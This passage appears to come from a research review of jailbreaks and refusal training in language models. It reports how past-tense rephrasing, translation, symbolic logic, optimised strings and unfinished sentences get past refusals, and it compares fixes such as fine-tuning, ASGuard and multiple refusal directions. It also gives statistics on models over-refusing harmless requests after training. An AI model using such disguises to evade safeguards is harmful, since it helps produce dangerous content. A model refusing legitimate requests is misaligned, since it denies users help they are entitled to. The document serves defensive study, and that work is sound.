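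These models have read an enormous amount of past-tense English, so lack of practice can't explain the past-tense failures. Differences in how they represent tenses aren't enough to explain them either. A model must also keep track of which language it is reading to reply in it, yet it still refuses harmful requests in German. Future-tense requests also differ from present-tense ones, but they got past refusal less often than past-tense requests did.

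A more likely difference is that the past tense can be a legitimate reason to answer. A translated request for help with a crime deserves the same response as the original, but a question about how people committed crimes in the past often deserves a full answer. Training for helpfulness probably includes many informative answers to questions about wars, frauds and poisonings. If so, the model has learned to treat historical questions as acceptable, and refusal training on present-tense requests does nothing to correct this. The summaries of o1's reasoning are consistent with this explanation.

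Measuring the harm signal in past-tense requests would help decide between the two explanations. The signal should fall if the model represents harm differently in different tenses, and stay high if the model has learned that historical questions are acceptable.

### Adding past-tense refusals to GPT-3.5 Turbo

Whatever causes the past-tense gap, developers can close it by training models to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion split the 100 JailbreakBench requests into two sets of 50. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of the requests in one set, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They tested the model on the other set, making 20 past-tense attempts at each request. All figures in the table are percentages.

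| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Past-tense success (Llama-3 70B judge) | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 47 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 61 |

The fix works on requests that weren't in the training set. Past-tense versions of 50 requests were enough to protect 50 others, so refusal generalised across subjects within the past tense just as it does within the present. (The baseline of 47% isn't possible with only 50 requests, so the figures without fine-tuning must come from all 100. This makes little difference when the success rate drops to zero.)

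Over-refusal depended on the ratio of refusals to ordinary conversations in the training data. Every version of the model was trained on the same 394 refusals, but the 2% mix also had about 19,300 ordinary conversations, the 5% mix 7,500 and the 30% mix 900. The ordinary conversations evidently limited how widely the model applied what it had learned. With the 2% mix, the model had a lower past-tense success rate than Llama-3 8B (27%) and refused fewer borderline requests (19% for Llama). Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off further.

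The model could have reached 0% without learning to recognise harm in past-tense requests, for example by declining any historical question that mentions a crime. The over-refusal test used harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, but apparently not in the past tense, so a model that refused to discuss the history of forgery might still have done fairly well on it. A better test would pair harmful past-tense requests with real questions from history lessons.

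### Plain fine-tuning and targeted repair in open models

The same fix had worse side effects in open models. Park and colleagues fine-tuned four of them on past-tense refusals, in mixes with 5% and 30% refusals. They compared the results with ASGuard, a repair that targets the attention heads they had linked to the past-tense failures. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of past-tense requests that succeeded, then the percentage of difficult harmless requests that the model refused.

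| Model | Before | Fine-tuned, 5% refusals | Fine-tuned, 30% refusals | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 28.9 | 21 / 50.8 | 3 / 80.3 | 8 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 98.5 | 8 / 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 70.5 | 0 / 89.0 | 0 / 94.9 | 19 / 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 43.5 | 21 / 57.9 | 8 / 91.8 | 9 / 69.2 |

Qwen's perfect score after plain fine-tuning is almost meaningless, because the model also refused nearly all the harmless requests in the test. The 5% mix stopped every past-tense attack on Gemma but cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 72.2 to 43.1. Direct preference optimisation did little harm, but it lowered the attack success rate by only one to four points. The harmless requests in this test are deliberately hard, so these refusal rates aren't comparable with those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

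ASGuard first trains a set of multipliers for the selected heads while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If $H_j$ is the output of head $j$, the repaired output is

$$H'_j = H_j \odot s_j$$

where $s_j$ holds one multiplier for each number in the output and $\odot$ multiplies the matching numbers. The researchers then keep these multipliers fixed and fine-tune the model's own weights on refusals. Finally, they remove the multipliers. Because the suspect heads have less influence during fine-tuning, the model has to learn to refuse by some other route, and it should keep that route when the heads return to normal.

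We can estimate roughly how plain fine-tuning would perform at ASGuard's level of protection by drawing a straight line between the results for the two mixes. It would refuse about 72% of the hard harmless requests in Llama, 88% in Qwen and 89% in OLMo. ASGuard refused 67%, 71% and 69%, so it was much better in Qwen and OLMo but only slightly better in Llama. In Gemma, ASGuard left half of the past-tense failures in place but preserved general knowledge.

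Even the targeted repair made Qwen refuse more than five times as many hard harmless requests as before. Park and colleagues also seem to have trained and tested on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. If so, their results are weaker evidence than the GPT-3.5 Turbo results about how models handle new requests.

When Park and colleagues searched the repaired Llama for heads linked to past-tense failures, they found only one of the original 11. They also report that some heads became better at telling the tenses apart, with one head's accuracy rising from 71.88% to 73.44%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 64 prompts, in which case the head got one more prompt right.

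### Closing a known gap and covering an unknown one

Training a model on examples of a known disguise can teach it to refuse harmful requests that use that disguise. Such training often doesn't prepare the model for disguises that nobody has thought of yet, and it sometimes makes other failures worse.

Park and colleagues also tested other attacks. They fine-tuned Llama against requests rewritten in symbolic logic, using a 30% mix of refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 0%, but the model's refusal rate on ordinary toxic prompts also fell, from 88.5% to 59.3%. Its refusal rate on the hard harmless requests fell from 28.9% to 1.6%. Fine-tuning against optimised strings of characters had a similar effect. The model had apparently learned to refuse when it saw logical notation or a strange string, and to answer otherwise. Fine-tuning on the same proportion of past-tense refusals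 instead raised the refusal rate on the hard harmless requests to 80.3%, and raised it only slightly on toxic prompts, to 91.9%. The results probably differ because past-tense questions look too much like ordinary ones for the model to use their form as a signal.

ASGuard did better on unfamiliar attacks. After the Llama model was repaired to resist past-tense rephrasing, the success rate of attacks using optimised strings also fell from 15% to 1%, and that of attacks using symbolic logic fell from 30% to 15%. However, the model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so it may not have learned anything specific about disguised harmful ones.

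Refusal training on unfinished sentences also generalized narrowly. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model to break off and refuse harmful requests that stop mid-sentence, using three of their nine types of ending. Attacks succeeded clearly less often with one of the trained types, but the drop was much smaller for the other two. Most of the six untrained types became slightly more effective at getting harmful answers. The protection also did not extend reliably to harmful subjects outside the training set. The same training made Qwen3-4B, which tends to reinterpret a harmful request instead of refusing it, give more harmful answers.

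### Training several independent refusal directions

A model might be better at refusing requests disguised in unfamiliar ways if it had several separate ways to refuse. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models "fail open", because suppressing one direction is usually enough to make them comply. They train models to keep refusing when part of the refusal mechanism fails.

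Their method has ten rounds. In each round they search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. They then remove this direction and all the earlier ones from the model's activations on harmful requests, and train the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of $Q_k$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the activation $h$ becomes

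$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

The rest is ordinary supervised refusal training, except that the model can't use any direction the researchers have already found. A second term keeps the trained model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing method, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations, lowered it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two methods was just short of statistical significance.

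The training used plain harmful requests and none of the six attacks, so the resistance it produced generalised to new inputs. In the most relevant attack, another model keeps rewording a request in ordinary language until the target answers. Its success rate fell from 11–32% to 1–4%, even though the attacker could adapt to the trained model. But none of the six attacks was a simple change of tense or a translation.

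Refusals of harmless prompts rose more than the paper's summary suggests. It reports 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts, but this figure averages easy Alpaca prompts with XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. On the XSTest prompts alone, average compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The training set also contained 200 other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be higher on an unfamiliar test.

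Coalson and Hong tested whether the new directions in Llama-3-8B worked independently. Ablating all ten raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. When training removed only the latest direction in each round, ablating the ten raised it to 97%. Attacks weakened the first five directions by between 10% and 58% and never suppressed all of them. The other five were almost inactive on real prompts, so the model's remaining ability to refuse may depend on something that a search for single directions doesn't capture.

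Having several routes to refusal helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a disguise blocks each of a model's five routes on 30% of requests. If the failures are independent, all five fail together on $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%, of requests. But if every route depends on the same signal of harm, which the model misses in 30% of requests, all five fail on 30%. Several refusal directions could therefore help a lot with an action failure, such as a past-tense request that the model recognises as harmful but still answers, but they would help little with a request in Zulu that the model hardly understands.

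### Training on principles and reasoning

Training a model on the reasons for refusing might help it refuse unfamiliar harmful requests, since the same reasons apply however a request is phrased. Results so far are uneven. Nguyen and colleagues found that written reasoning greatly reduced harmful answers on one set of disguised requests but hardly at all on another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that OpenAI trained the reasoning of its o1 models on its usage policies, yet the models still usually answered harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 refused past-tense requests more often, but OpenAI hasn't shown which part of its training made the difference.

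The content of the principles may also matter. In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, virtue ethics produced the safest models when training covered many kinds of harm, with 4.4% harmful answers overall, compared with 7.8% for consequentialism. When training covered only harassment, consequentialism did better, with 18.5% compared with 22.0% for virtue ethics. The researchers trained only one model for each combination, so differences this small could be chance.

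The principles based on obedience to humans did worst in both conditions, at 15.8% and 35.8%, and this gap is more convincing. A model trained to value obedience has less reason to refuse a user's harmful request. All of these tests varied the kind of harm but kept the requests direct and in English, so even the safest of these models might answer the same requests if they were rephrased in the past tense or translated into Yoruba.
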